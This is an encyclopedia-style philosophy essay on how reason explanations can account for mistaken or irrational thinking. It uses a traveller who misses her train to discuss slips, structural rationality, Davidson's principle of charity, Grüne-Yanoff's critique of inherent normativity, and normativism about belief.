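# Explaining and criticising irrational or mistaken reasoning

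## Mistakes, irrationality and reason explanations

People ordinarily explain what others believe and do by citing reasons. They might say, for example, that someone took an umbrella because she thought it would rain. But much human reasoning is inconsistent, careless or wrong, and philosophers disagree about how such explanations can account for it, and about what entitles one person to criticise another's thinking. The debate spans the philosophy of action (the study of intentional action), epistemology (the study of knowledge and justified belief) and decision theory (the mathematical theory of choice).

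A small misfortune brings out most of the distinctions it needs. A traveller wants to catch the only train of the afternoon, which leaves at five. The walk to the station takes an hour, so she has to be out of the house by four. She misses the train. It might have happened in any of these ways:

- She looked up the departure in a timetable that the railway had misprinted. It gave six o'clock, so she set out just before five.
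- She had the right time. At two she lay down for a nap, counted "two, three, four", and set her alarm for three hours instead of two.
- She believed that the train left at five, because she had read it on the departure board, and also that it left at six, because a friend had told her so. She promised to ring her sister from the train at ten past five, accepted an invitation to tea at half past four, and never put the two together.
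- She knew all the times, judged at four that she ought to leave, and stayed on the sofa with her novel.

### Error, luck, slips and irrationality

A traveller who relies on a misprinted timetable has a false belief but reasons well. Timetables are usually reliable, and she drew the right conclusion from this one and acted on it. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, remarks that even trying to square the circle is sensible for someone who does not know that it is impossible.

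If the traveller had left at four and a landslip had closed the road, she would have missed the train through bad luck, without making a mistake. In *Agency and Mistakes*, Amaya explains the difference between mistakes and bad luck by separating what makes behaviour an action from what makes an action successful. A mistake is behaviour that is rational enough to count as an action but falls below some reasonable standard of success. People can therefore deny that they made a mistake in two ways. "I didn't know" disputes whether they fell below a reasonable standard, and the traveller can say this because of the misprint. "It was just bad luck" disputes whether the outcome was their own doing, and she could say this if the landslip had closed the road.

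The miscounted hours are a slip, a mistake that arises on the way from attitude to action. Amaya complains that philosophers mostly discuss mistakes that begin in a faulty attitude, such as Davidson's example of a passenger who boards a plane for London, Ontario, believing it is going to London, England. In a slip, by contrast, someone might decide in the morning to have a milkshake at lunch, go to the usual salad bar out of habit, and remember the milkshake only after finishing the salad. He has not changed his mind, and neither the plan nor the habit was a bad one. Another example, from Amaya's *Out of Habit*, is writing last year's date on a cheque in early January. Anscombe dismissed mistakes of this kind as a rare exception, but Amaya answers that, judging by people's own reports, they are at least as common as weakness of will.

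Amaya's slips are slips of action, but what he calls performance mistakes also include failures to use what one knows when deliberating. The traveller's miscount is one of these, because she knows how to count hours and would get the answer right on a second try. Philosophers call this a performance error, a lapse in applying a rule that the reasoner has. A traveller who always counted the starting hour as one of the hours ahead would have set the same alarm and missed the same train, but because she had the wrong rule. One afternoon's evidence would not be enough to distinguish the two cases.

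The two departure times and the novel both involve a conflict within the traveller's own mind. Davidson considers only irrationality of this sort, and sets aside cases in which someone merely fails to do what others think reasonable. In *Explaining Irrational Actions*, Summers (2017) draws the same distinction with the example of packing for a holiday. Packing only *War and Peace* when one does not enjoy Russian novels is a bad decision, but packing only the Russian edition when one wants something to read and cannot read Russian is irrational, because the choice conflicts with beliefs and desires that the packer is aware of.

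To be irrational in this sense, a thing must first be the sort of thing that can be rational. A stopped station clock shows the wrong time, and a toaster burns the bread, but neither is irrational. They are arational: the standards of rationality do not apply to them. Davidson's phrase for irrationality is "a failure within the house of reason", and the toaster was never in the house. A charge of irrationality is in this way a backhanded compliment, since it credits its target with beliefs and aims that could have fitted together better. (The word "arational" has another use in the literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* mention that Rosalind Hursthouse applies it to a class of actions, performed by people who are perfectly capable of reasoning.)

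### Structural rationality

Structural rationality concerns whether a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, and a failure of fit among attitudes held at one time is called incoherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) contrasts structural rationality with substantive rationality, which consists in responding correctly to reasons. Someone who stakes her life savings on a horse race may have beliefs and intentions that fit together perfectly, but her plan is flawed because there are strong reasons against it. Similarly, a baseball fan who honestly overrates the evidence that her team will win today responds badly to her evidence, but she has not noticed this and her attitudes do not clash.

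The two kinds of verdict also require different information. We need to know what else the traveller had read, and how often the railway makes printing errors, to decide whether she was right to trust the timetable. But suppose she believes both that a train leaves at five o'clock and that the same train leaves at six. We can see that something is wrong without knowing when the train leaves or which belief has better support.

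Philosophers usually spell out structural rationality as a list of requirements. Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, opens with the requirements on contradictory beliefs and on necessary means, and decision theory supplies one on preferences. For any person N, and with all the attitudes held at the same time, rationality requires that:

- (consistency of belief) N does not both believe *p* and believe not-*p*;
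- (necessary means) N does not intend an end *E*, believe that doing *M* is necessary for *E*, and yet not intend to do *M*;
- (transitivity of preference) if N prefers *A* to *B* and prefers *B* to *C*, then N prefers *A* to *C*.

The traveller with two departure times breaks the requirement of consistency, given that she believes a train that leaves at six does not leave at five. She would break the requirement on means if she intended to catch the train and believed that she had to leave by four to catch it, but did not intend to leave by four. For preferences, Davidson imagines someone choosing among three houses to rent: a large one at $1,000 a month, a medium one at $800 and a small one at $600. She prefers the large to the medium and the medium to the small, since each time the extra cost is modest, but she prefers the small to the large because that difference in cost is too great.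 Her preferences violate transitivity by forming a circle, so whichever house she considers, she prefers another. A renter who had the first two preferences but no preference between the large house and the small one would also violate transitivity, although her preferences would not form a circle.

The condition that someone holds the attitudes at the same time excludes cases where she has only changed her mind. For example, a traveller might believe in the morning that the train leaves at six, then read the departure board at noon and believe from then on that it leaves at five.

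Philosophers dispute what the requirements demand of someone who breaks them. As worded above, the requirement on means is "wide-scope". It forbids a combination, so the traveller can comply by deciding to leave at four, by giving up the trip, or by dropping the belief that she must leave by then. On the "narrow-scope" alternative, if N intends the end and believes the means necessary, then rationality requires N to intend the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structural rationality illustrates the difference with Ava, an environmental activist who believes that she ought to extinguish all human life. On the narrow reading of the parallel requirement for beliefs about what one ought to do, rationality requires Ava to intend to do it. On the wide reading, she may give up the belief instead. Defenders of the narrow reading reply that forming an intention because one believes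 one ought to act is more rational than dropping the belief merely because the intention is missing. That is a fair point about which way to reason, but it does not affect the verdict, which both sides accept, that the combination is incoherent.

Inconsistent beliefs may not always be irrational. Some contradictions take a long proof to uncover. An author who stands by each claim in her book but says in the preface that at least one is surely false has inconsistent beliefs that many philosophers regard as sensible. The traveller who miscounts the hours also has inconsistent beliefs, on a smaller scale. She believes that it is two o'clock, that she must get up at four, and that four o'clock is three hours away, which cannot all be true.

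Davidson was similarly confused when he walked into his neighbour's house, thinking it was his own. His neighbour's wife was there and offered him a drink, which he thought was very kind. He supposed that his own wife had moved the furniture and added some new pieces. He realised where he was only when he noticed that the room was a mirror image of his own. Davidson denies that his mistaken belief was irrational by itself, since it had never occurred to him that he might be in another house. But he says he was inconsistent, because he accepted, like everyone else, that a person who has to keep inventing strange explanations should consider another hypothesis, and he had not done so. The same mistake can therefore involve both a slip in reasoning and an incoherent state of mind that results from it.

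The traveller with the novel also breaks the requirement to intend to do what one believes one ought to do. *Reasons and rationality* calls this requirement enkrasia. Violating it is akrasia, acting against one's own judgement of what it would be best to do. If she still intends to catch the train while she reads on, she breaks the requirement on means as well. Philosophers have long been puzzled about whether anyone can knowingly act against their own judgement in this way.

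Some philosophers, including Broome, hold that rationality consists only of structural requirements. In an example of Broome's that the encyclopedia retells, Lois has a piece of fish that, unknown to her, contains salmonella. There is a decisive reason not to eat it, but she is not irrational if she does. Philosophers who count responsiveness to reasons as part of rationality reply that rationality only requires people to respond to reasons their evidence makes available to them. Most epistemologists side with these philosophers, at least about belief, because someone who ignores the evidence seems irrational however coherent her other beliefs are. The traveller who trusted the misprint is rational on both views.

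### Reasons for acting and causes of behaviour

A woman believes that her train leaves at six, but it leaves at five. The actual departure time is a normative reason for her to set out at four, meaning a consideration that in fact counts in favour of a belief or action, even though she does not know it. Her motivating reason, the consideration in the light of which she acts, is that the train leaves at six. A motivating reason can be good or bad, and, as here, it can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may help to reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but some ministers vote for it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The entry quotes the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who cautions that these are not two sorts of reason. People use a single notion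 to answer two questions, whether there was a good reason to act and what moved the person who acted, and sometimes one consideration answers both.

The reasons that explain an action can also differ from the considerations that the agent takes to favour it. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. No normative reason supports the killing. He takes her infidelity to favour killing her, but she has been faithful. The killing is explained by the fact that he believes she has been unfaithful, and also by his jealousy, which he does not weigh as a consideration.

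Philosophers disagree about how far false beliefs can provide normative reasons. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man orders a gin and tonic and receives a glass of petrol that looks just like one. Objectivists say he has no normative reason to drink it. Perspectivists say his reasonable belief that it is a gin and tonic gives him one, because he would be acting rationally, and acting rationally means acting for reasons one has. The definition above is objectivist. Objectivists need not call the man irrational, because they can say that acting rationally requires only acting consistently with one's beliefs, provided those beliefs are rational.

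A reason explanation accounts for a belief or action by the attitudes or considerations that led the agent to it. Davidson takes an example from Hume, of a man who exercises because he wants to stay healthy. The man's desire for health and his belief that exercise brings it explain the exercise only if their contents imply that there is something desirable about exercising, and only if they caused him to exercise. If he wants to be healthy but goes running only to impress a neighbour, his desire for health makes the running look sensible but doesn't explain it. Davidson adds that meeting both conditions is still not enough. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the man on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. The desire fits the result and caused it, but the climber did not let go for a reason.

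Other explanations cite only causes. If a roof tile had struck the traveller on the head at four, the blow would explain why she was still at home at five, without any reference to her desires or beliefs. Summers imagines a sleeper attached to a machine that lifts him into a sitting position. He may have wanted to sit up before he dozed off, and may even be dreaming of it, but the machine explains why he sits up. A harder case is a man under hypnosis who feels like sitting up whenever a bell rings, and thinks that he will fetch some water. His desire fits what he does, but on Summers's view the best explanation is the hypnosis that gave him the desire.

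The traveller's reasons explain everything she did with the misprinted timetable, but only part of what happened on the other afternoons. She set the alarm for three hours because she thought four o'clock was three hours away, but she had no reason to think so, and the cause may have been just drowsiness. She got each of the two departure times from a source she trusted, but that does not explain why she went on believing both. The pleasure of the novel explains why she stayed on the sofa, though she judged it the weaker consideration.

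Can such departures from rationality be explained, and if so, by reasons or only by causes? What justifies an observer in saying that the traveller reasoned badly, when she might have had odd information or cared less about the train than she let on? If several people reason badly, what makes one person's reasoning worse than another's? And which of these people may others criticise for reasoning badly?

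## Must a reason explanation present the agent as rational?

Several influential philosophers have held that explaining an action by the agent's reasons requires presenting the agent as largely rational. On this view, standards of good reasoning limit how much bad reasoning a reason explanation can contain. Grüne-Yanoff (2008), in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, calls this view inherent normativity and rejects it. He finds it in Davidson, who wrote of an "irreducibly normative element in all attributions of attitude". John McDowell held that explanations by attitudes make things intelligible by revealing them to be, at least approximately, "as they rationally ought to be". Daniel Dennett wrote that when people are not rational "the cases defy description in ordinary terms of belief and desire", and he used "rational" as a general term of approval for ways of thinking.

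On McDowell's view, someone who explains why a woman sold her house has to compare her thinking with how she ought, rationally, to have thought. This is a stronger claim than that most people are fairly sensible. An engineer, by contrast, can explain why a bridge fell down without supposing that it fell as it ought to have. The social sciences would then need a different kind of explanation from the natural sciences, which is the conclusion Grüne-Yanoff most wants to resist. Standard economic models derive people's choices from preferences that are transitive and complete (they rank any two options) and from beliefs that obey the laws of probability. Few economists openly defend inherent normativity, but Grüne-Yanoff suspects that many take it for granted, because economists went so long without developing models of irrational behaviour.

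### The argument from interpretation

The main argument for inherent normativity comes from Davidson's account of how one person can find out what another thinks. It has three premises:

1. Only interpretation fixes what someone believes, wants and intends.
2. Interpretation needs a principle of charity, which tells the interpreter to favour readings on which the other person's beliefs are mostly true and fit together.
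3. To follow that principle is to find the person largely rational.

If all three are true, anyone who ascribes attitudes to an agent, and so anyone who gives a reason explanation, must find the agent largely rational.

In *Mental Events*, Davidson considers a man who is asked "Is there life on Mars?" and answers "Yes". His answer shows a belief in life on Mars only if he understands English, made the sound intentionally, and meant it as a reply. Each of these conditions involves more of his attitudes. Davidson concludes that nobody can assign beliefs to a person one at a time, because the content of a belief depends on its place in a pattern of other attitudes.

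This does not yet show that interpretation determines the pattern, since people might have patterns of attitudes that interpreters can only guess at. Lepore and Ludwig, in *Davidson*, point out that Davidson needs a further assumption. He imagines a radical interpreter, who starts with no knowledge of what a speaker means or thinks, and he assumes that her position is the basic one for understanding what attitudes are. If it is, then whatever she has to suppose about speakers is part of what it is to be a speaker, and does not merely reflect her lack of evidence. Much of the argument depends on this assumption. Without it, the interpreter might be like a detective who has to assume that a witness is honest to make progress on a case, even though witnesses can lie.

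An interpreter needs charity because she starts out knowing neither what a speaker believes nor what his words mean, and she needs each to work out the other. Suppose a speaker of an unknown language utters the same sentence whenever a train pulls in. He may believe that a train is coming and be saying so. Or he may be saying that a dragon is coming, because he mistakes trains for dragons. His behaviour fits both readings. As Lepore and Ludwig explain, Davidson breaks the circle by holding belief constant. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is responding to the same features of the world that she would respond to in his place, and uses that assumption to work out what his sentence means.

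Davidson later called this part of charity the principle of correspondence. Under a second part, the principle of coherence, the interpreter should take the speaker's attitudes to fit together in ways that make for rational thought and action, as far as his behaviour allows. Coherence links charity most directly to reason explanations, because the interpreter also has to connect what the speaker believes and wants with what he does.

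Davidson argues that we need charity to accuse people of mistakes, and so it is not a kindness. A mistaken belief has to be about something, he says, and the person's other beliefs settle what it is about. Gozzano (1999), in *Davidson on Rationality and Irrationality*, quotes Davidson's example of the ancients who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. Our earth is a large, cool, solid body that circles a very hot star. Davidson asks whether we can be certain that someone who believed none of this had a belief about the earth.

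Neither Davidson nor Dennett requires people to be perfectly rational. If a sailor calls a ketch a yawl because he has poor eyesight, or because a normally reliable friend taught him the wrong names, Davidson would not count the error against his rationality. Davidson also accepts that people are sometimes really irrational, but only against a background of rational attitudes. In a passage that Gozzano quotes, Davidson adds that the more "flamboyant" the irrationality we ascribe, the less clear it is how to describe any of the person's attitudes. Dennett's standard is more practical. He judges a way of reasoning by whether it works most of the time in the situations it is designed for, which leaves room for occasional malfunctions.

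### The comparison with measuring length

Davidson supports his view by comparing the ascription of attitudes with the measurement of length. Write L(x, y) for "x is longer than y". Measurement depends on a law of transitivity:

(L) If L(x, y) and L(y, z), then L(x, z).

If the law failed, nobody could consistently rank objects by length, let alone give them lengths in metres. We also need some test for telling which of two objects is longer. For example, we might lay two rods side by side with their ends level and see which one sticks out. Write O(x, y) for the result that x sticks out beyond y. The test then gives us a second principle:

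(M) If O(x, y), then L(x, y).

Since no two things can each be longer than the other, the two principles together rule out a circle in which rod *a* sticks out beyond *b*, *b* beyond *c*, and *c* beyond *a*. Suppose someone seems to observe one anyway. She could give up (L), but then she would have no use for the concept of length. She could give up (M) and say the test was a bad one, but then it is unclear what she meant by "longer". Or she could decide that the rods were not rigid. Davidson thinks nothing forces her to choose any particular one of these answers. The principles of measurement work as a group and together partly constitute our idea of a rigid physical object.

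Davidson thinks the principles of rationality similarly constitute our idea of someone with beliefs and desires. The counterpart of the three rods is the renter who prefers the large house to the medium, the medium to the small and the small to the large. According to Davidson, when a person's preferences violate transitivity, they no longer have a clear connection with her choices, and this undermines the meaning of "prefers".

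Grüne-Yanoff replies that theorists can supply such a connection, and that Thomas Schwartz did so in 1972 with a theory that derives choices from intransitive preferences. To see how this is possible, suppose the renter can also have a damp cottage, which she likes less than any of the three houses. Suppose too that she chooses by finding the smallest group of options such that she prefers nothing outside the group to anything in it, and then taking any member of that group. Here the group consists of the three houses. This rule predicts that she will refuse the cottage, though not which house she will take. It also predicts that if another tenant takes the large house, she will choose the medium one. Her preferences therefore help to explain what she does even though they are circular.

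The example shows that preference differs from length, because preferences can still guide choices when they are cyclical, whereas lengths would be useless for measuring if they were cyclical. Grüne-Yanoff also points out that a theory like Schwartz's allows widespread and systematic violations of transitivity, not just the occasional lapses that Davidson accepts.

But Grüne-Yanoff's conclusion that rationality, understood as a norm, cannot be constitutive of interpretation does not follow from this. Schwartz's theory shows that an interpreter can do without transitivity while keeping her other assumptions. In the example, we still assume that the renter can tell the houses apart, knows what they cost, and acts on her preferences when only two options remain. It may be possible to interpret someone after dropping any one principle of rationality, but not after dropping all of them. Davidson's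 talk of principles that work as a group suggests this weaker position, although his remarks about transitivity commit him to more.

### Two requirements on explanation

Grüne-Yanoff formulates two requirements to make the dispute more precise. One is the rationality requirement, which he thinks defenders of inherent normativity accept. Under this requirement, when we explain an action by attitudes, we must ascribe attitudes that make the agent as rational as possible by norms of good reasoning. These norms might rest on general principles, such as those of logic and probability, or on the benefits of reasoning in a certain way. Grüne-Yanoff leaves open how rational the agent has to be, so that nobody can dismiss his criticisms as aimed at an impossibly high standard.

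The rationality requirement also differs from the common methodological advice to start by assuming that people are rational. An economist who studies how people play a game may begin with that assumption, compare her predictions with what the players do, and revise the assumption where it fails. Grüne-Yanoff does not object to this. Defenders of inherent normativity, by contrast, hold that no reason explanation is possible if the agent falls below some minimum of rationality.

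His alternative is the intelligibility requirement. The attitudes we ascribe must make it intelligible how the agent got from them to her intention, and this means that we can state a well-behaved rule of inference that permits the step. A rule is well-behaved if it meets four conditions:

- it draws conclusions only from attitudes that we ascribe to the agent;
- its conclusion is the intention or attitude that we want to explain;
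- it has a general form;
- it is not "explosive", meaning that it does not allow every conclusion to follow.

Generality matters because a rule that covered only one occasion would just redescribe what happened then. The rule can still be limited to a narrow subject, such as counting hours.

Grüne-Yanoff illustrates explosiveness with "tonk", a connective that the logician Arthur Prior invented in 1960. Tonk borrows one rule from "or" and another from "and". We may infer "p tonk q" from "p", just as we may infer "p or q" from "p". We may also infer "q" from "p tonk q", just as we may infer "q" from "p and q". Someone who reasons with tonk can begin with "the train leaves at five", infer "the train leaves at five tonk the moon is made of cheese", and conclude that the moon is made of cheese. She could reach any other conclusion in the same way. If we tried to explain her behaviour by her use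 of tonk, our explanation would fit anything she might do, so it would not explain why she did one thing rather than another.

The four conditions do not require good reasoning. The traveller who always counts the starting hour as one of the hours ahead follows a wrong rule that still meets all of them. Her rule works from her beliefs about the time, is general, and gives one answer in each case.

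### Three explanations that cite bad reasoning

Grüne-Yanoff offers three explanations that he thinks succeed although they violate the rationality requirement. The first concerns an experiment that the psychologists Wason and Shapiro published in 1971. They laid out four cards, showing A, B, 2 and 3, and told their subjects that each card had a letter on one side and a number on the other. They then gave the subjects the statement that if one side of a card shows an A, the other side shows an even number. The subjects had to pick the cards they needed to turn over to find out whether the statement was true.

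The right answer is the A and the 3, because an odd number behind the A or an A behind the 3 would refute the statement. Nothing on the backs of the other two cards could refute it. According to Grüne-Yanoff, the most common response was to pick only the A, and few subjects checked the 3.

Grüne-Yanoff explains this by ascribing to the subjects a logic that lacks a rule. They use modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if A then C" and "A" to "C", to infer that the card with the A should have an even number on its back. They neglect modus tollens, which takes us from "if A then C" and "not C" to "not A", so they don't infer that the card with the 3 should not have an A on its back. Their reasoning breaks a rule of classical logic and misses useful information, and Grüne-Yanoff thinks most people could see what was wrong with it after brief reflection. He grants that some further story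 might show that the subjects had good reasons to reason this way, but we can accept the explanation without finding one.

The case shows that an explainer need not find a good reason behind every inference. It is weaker evidence against Davidson's claim about the background, because the explanation assumes that the subjects understood the instructions, wanted to test the statement, and applied modus ponens correctly. It would fail if they had done none of these things.

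Grüne-Yanoff takes his second case from Levin (1988). A competent speaker of English repeatedly sees that something is so and then says that it is not. Suppose she looks out at falling snow and says, "It isn't snowing." This is baffling until we learn that she believes the trains will stop if it snows, and that she badly wants them to run. She is a wishful thinker, who follows this rule:

- she believes that if *p* then *q*;
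- she desires that not-*q*;
- so she believes that not-*p*.

No theory of good reasoning recommends drawing a belief from a desire in this way, and other people could easily exploit someone who reasoned that way. But once we know the rule, we can understand what she says about the snow and predict what she will say about the next unwelcome fact.

Her rule looks like modus tollens with a desire in place of a belief. If she *believed* that the trains would run, and that snow would stop them, she could properly conclude that it was not snowing. We can follow her partly because the rest of the inference is familiar. We also rely on her other thoughts being more rational. We know that she believes snow stops trains because she has said so, and we trust that she meant it because her words usually match what is in front of her. If all her statements expressed wishes, we could not tell that "It isn't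 snowing" means what it means in English, or identify the belief about trains that her rule needs as a premise.

This supports Davidson's view that we can recognise irrationality only against a background of rational thought. It does not support the rationality requirement as Grüne-Yanoff states it, because someone whose thought is otherwise rational can still reason with a systematic and unexcused fault. Davidson would add that her wish causes her belief without being a reason for it, and so might refuse to call this a reason explanation. But the explanation uses the content of her attitudes, so it does more than cite a cause such as a blow to the head.

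The third case comes from a study by Knodel and van de Walle (1967) of infant deaths in southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Mothers within a village mostly followed the same breastfeeding practice, but the share who never breastfed varied by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and infant deaths varied with it. The customs predated the sixteenth century. Villagers could presumably have seen that fewer children died elsewhere, but they kept doing what others in their village did. Grüne-Yanoff ascribes to them the rule of intending to do whatever they believe the relevant people do.

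Some mothers may have had good reasons to conform. When a woman from northern Germany moved to Bavaria and breastfed as she was used to doing, her neighbours condemned and threatened her, so giving in would have been understandable. But Grüne-Yanoff regards such pressure as rare and thinks most women copied their neighbours without deliberating.

This is the least convincing of his three cases. People who copy their neighbours' ways of cooking, farming and caring for children usually do well enough, since people tend to notice practices that fail badly. Dennett judges a method by how it works most of the time in the situations it is meant for, so he could accept copying as a rational habit that had terrible results here. A villager may also have found it hard to connect the deaths with feeding, since neighbouring regions may have differed in many other ways.

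### Strength, addressee and justification

A defender of inherent normativity might reply that the intelligibility requirement already contains at least a thin norm of rationality. Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for keeping the requirements separate.

The intelligibility requirement is weaker than the rationality requirement. We can understand someone's motivating reasons, and see how they led to her action, without thinking that they justified it. A defender of the rationality requirement could answer that the agent need only be *as rational as possible*. If the evidence rules out every more charitable interpretation of the card task, then a logic without modus tollens is the most rational one we can ascribe, and the explanation meets the requirement. Grüne-Yanoff's response relies on the controversial claim that no norm of rationality ranks bad reasoning above worse reasoning. Without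 that claim, the card task does not refute the rationality requirement.

The requirements also apply to different people. Norms of rationality govern how reasoners should think, and they would apply even if nobody ever explained anyone's behaviour. The intelligibility requirement governs how explainers should build a theory. Grüne-Yanoff adds that we may use attitudes to explain the conduct of animals, machines or even plants, although they do not reason in any standard sense. The intelligibility requirement would then apply to our theory, although norms of reasoning would not apply to the things whose conduct it explains.

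This is correct, but it does not settle whether explainers have to use norms of rationality. Davidson's principle of charity is a rule for interpreters, but they cannot follow it without some idea of what good reasoning is. Similarly, translators who are told to write grammatical German cannot do so without applying the norms of German grammar.

Finally, the two requirements have different justifications. The intelligibility requirement follows from scientists' general need for theories they can use, which means being able to grasp how a theory generates its predictions. Theories of gases and theories of how people form intentions must therefore both describe regularities that scientists can grasp. Norms of rationality rest on principles of logic and probability, or on the benefits of reasoning well. Since the regularities in a theory of gases are not norms for gases, Grüne-Yanoff sees no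 reason to treat the regularities in a theory of action as norms for agents.

### Ascribing a belief and its negation

Grüne-Yanoff, however, accepts one constraint that looks very much like a norm of rationality. He writes that it is meaningless to ascribe to someone a belief that A and a belief that not-A at the same time. The consistency requirement forbids exactly this pair of beliefs. If nobody can hold both, then every intelligible agent is consistent at least to this extent.

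Gozzano reports that Davidson is more permissive and thinks someone can believe *p* and also believe not-*p*, as long as she does not believe the contradiction "*p* and not-*p*". This seems to be the better view. We can understand how the traveller with two departure times had such a pair of beliefs, and they help to explain why her afternoon plans clashed. The wishful thinker is also a problem for the ban. She sees the snow, and people who see snow normally come to believe that it is snowing. Unless her wish somehow prevents that belief from forming, she believes that it is snowing and also believes that it is not, and the ban makes Grüne-Yanoff's own example meaningless.

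He could defend the ban by appealing to explosion, the principle of classical logic that anything follows from a contradiction. From "the train leaves at five", we may infer "the train leaves at five or the moon is made of cheese". If we add "the train does not leave at five", we can conclude that the moon is made of cheese. An agent with inconsistent beliefs who drew every such consequence would be as uninformative to study as the user of tonk.

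But real people do not draw every such consequence, and we need not ascribe to them a logic that allows it. Grüne-Yanoff is willing to ascribe a weakened logic to the people in the card task. He could also ascribe to the traveller a logic in which her two beliefs about the train are not combined and so imply nothing about the moon. His four conditions would then permit her inconsistent beliefs, and he could drop the ban on them. An interpreter would still need some consistency. If we ascribed to someone the negation of each of her beliefs along with the belief itself, our ascriptions would fit whatever she did. We can object that this would make our theory empty without taking any view about how she ought to think.

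### Using a norm without endorsing it

Even if interpreters have to find people largely rational, it may not follow that their explanations are normative. Grüne-Yanoff makes this point about evolution. The economist Ken Binmore argued that people with inconsistent preferences will sometimes go wrong, and so will be at a disadvantage against those who are always right. If natural selection has made people rational for this reason, anyone who explains their behaviour should take their rationality into account. But that rationality would be a fact about people, and whether they *ought* to be rational would make no difference to the explanation.

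The same point applies to charity. An interpreter can use the rules of logic to work out what someone believes without approving of the person's reasoning, just as an observer can use the rules of chess to predict a player's moves without caring whether anyone ought to play by them.

Davidson has a reply. The rules of chess are fixed in advance, but he thinks an interpreter has no complete list of the rules of rational thought. In *Mental Events*, he describes her as constantly adjusting her theory of a person as evidence accumulates, guided by what would make the person's attitudes cogent as a whole. She has to use her own judgement about what makes sense. This is a good description of how people come to understand one another, but it is doubtful that it makes the result normative. *Normativité et irréductibilité du mental* (*Dialectica*, 2002) agrees with Davidson that mental concepts do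 not reduce to physical ones, but attributes this to holism and the flexibility of the principles we use in interpretation rather than to norms.

G. F. Schueler (2003) argues from the agent's own point of view. On this account, people who act for reasons must see something as counting in favour of what they do, so a reason explanation has to ascribe to them a view about what they should do. Schueler concludes that reason explanations are always normative in at least a minimal sense.

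Grüne-Yanoff makes two replies. One is that people often act on reasons they are unaware of. He imagines Hans, who has elaborate table manners because he wants to appear sophisticated. His parents trained him to eat like this, and he has never thought that he *should* do so to impress people. Grüne-Yanoff still regards the wish to appear sophisticated as Hans's reason, especially if it also explains his mannered way of talking. Schueler could fairly object that the training explains the manners just as well, and that the training is a cause, not a reason.

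The other reply is stronger. When we say that Hans thinks he has a good reason, we report a fact about Hans. We can explain Othello's murder of Desdemona by what he thought favoured it without agreeing with him. His evaluation explains the murder only because he tends to do what he thinks he has reason to do. That tendency is another fact about him, and people do not always have it to the same degree. For example, the traveller stayed on the sofa with her novel even though she judged that she should leave.

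Henderson (2002), in *Norms, normative principles, and explanation*, defends the general principle behind this reply. He argues that norms, insofar as they have real normative force, never explain what people do. Suppose that rationality requires the traveller to leave by four, and that she does. She leaves because she accepted that she had to, or was disposed to reason in that way. She would also have left if the requirement she accepted had been mistaken. Henderson's argument leaves Schueler with the modest point that explanations of action often mention what agents value, though we can give such explanations without endorsing those values.

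Grüne-Yanoff responds in a similar way to Alan Millar's observation that we do not regard our own intentions as mere tendencies. Someone who intends to catch a train thinks she must take the necessary steps or give up the plan. Grüne-Yanoff agrees, but replies that this is how things look to someone deciding what to do. She need not decide anything when she later explains why she, or someone else, caught the train.

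### Norms in the nature of belief

These replies concern what an explainer has to think about an agent. They do not address the possibility that beliefs and desires are themselves partly normative, so that anyone who mentions them already invokes norms. Ralph Wedgwood's central idea in *The Nature of Normativity* is that nobody can explain what beliefs, desires and decisions are without stating normative facts. In *The normativity of the intentional* (2007), he finds many of the existing arguments for this idea unsuccessful and sketches one that he thinks may work.

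On Wedgwood's view, having a concept involves being disposed to reason with it correctly, at least in basic ways. Someone who never accepted any of the simplest inferences with "if" would not have the concept of "if". *Normativism defended* explains how this is compatible with the evidence that people reason badly. The dispositions operate only when other things are equal, so something may prevent them from showing. A glass packed in straw is still fragile, even though the straw keeps it from breaking. Similarly, the people who ignored the 3 in the card task might be disposed to reason by modus tollens, even though the unfamiliar puzzle kept them from doing so.

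Grüne-Yanoff's own description of the task gives Wedgwood some support. If most people can see after brief reflection that they should have checked the 3, they seem to have already had the relevant ability. In that case, the explanation that they follow a logic without modus tollens describes what they did on one occasion, but may be wrong about which rules they have.

If Wedgwood's defence can count any failure to reason correctly as interference with a hidden disposition, then no amount of bad reasoning would be evidence against his view. He needs an independent way to identify sources of interference, such as fatigue, haste or confusing instructions, and to check that people reason better without them. An experimenter could try this in the case of the cards. The wishful thinker is a harder case, since the rule that distorts her beliefs might operate whenever she cares about the outcome.

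Georges Rey also doubts that the dispositions, where they exist, have anything to do with norms. In *Resisting normativism in psychology* (2007), he opposes the claim that an adequate theory of mental states involves considerations of value that the natural sciences do not need. Rey accepts limits on which attitudes we can ascribe together, but regards them as connections between concepts. Perhaps nobody can have the concept of "if" without accepting some inferences with it, but Rey thinks this is no more a norm for thinkers than having been married is a norm for widows. He also points out that psychologists regularly explain systematic fallacies by ascribing beliefs and other attitudes to the people who commit them.

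Wedgwood must therefore show both that some correct reasoning is necessary for having beliefs and that its correctness helps explain why it is necessary. A psychologist who wants to know why someone left the 3 unturned can ascribe beliefs about the cards and a faulty rule of inference without first settling whether Wedgwood is right about this.

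## Can a departure from rationality be explained?

Davidson's "Paradoxes of Irrationality" presents a dilemma for anyone who tries to explain irrationality. If we explain an irrational action too well, we make so much sense of it that it no longer looks irrational. But if we are too quick to call someone's attitudes incoherent, we give up the assumption that most of them fit together. Davidson thinks that without this assumption, we cannot say what the person believes and wants, or that they have gone wrong.

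A reason explanation can explain a departure from rationality too well, because it shows what the agent saw in the action. Suppose we explain why the traveller stayed on the sofa by describing how absorbing her novel was and how much she hates cold platforms. The more such details we add, the more sensible staying seems, and the more we suspect that she really thought it the better choice.

Summers describes a similar difficulty with the example of someone who eats a fourth piece of cake after resolving to stop. If we say that he ate it because it tasted good, he seems to have made a bad decision at most. If we say that an impaired brain region made him do it, we explain why his body moved but no longer treat the eating as something he did. Summers thinks theories of addiction face the same choice. On Timothy Schroeder's theory, a drug changes the brain's reward system so that the addict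 responds to the drug as if it were more rewarding than he believes it is. If this change gives him a new reason to take the drug, such as avoiding a painful withdrawal, then taking it is an ordinary decision. If the change moves him whatever his reasons are, then he is like the sleeper whom the machine made sit up.

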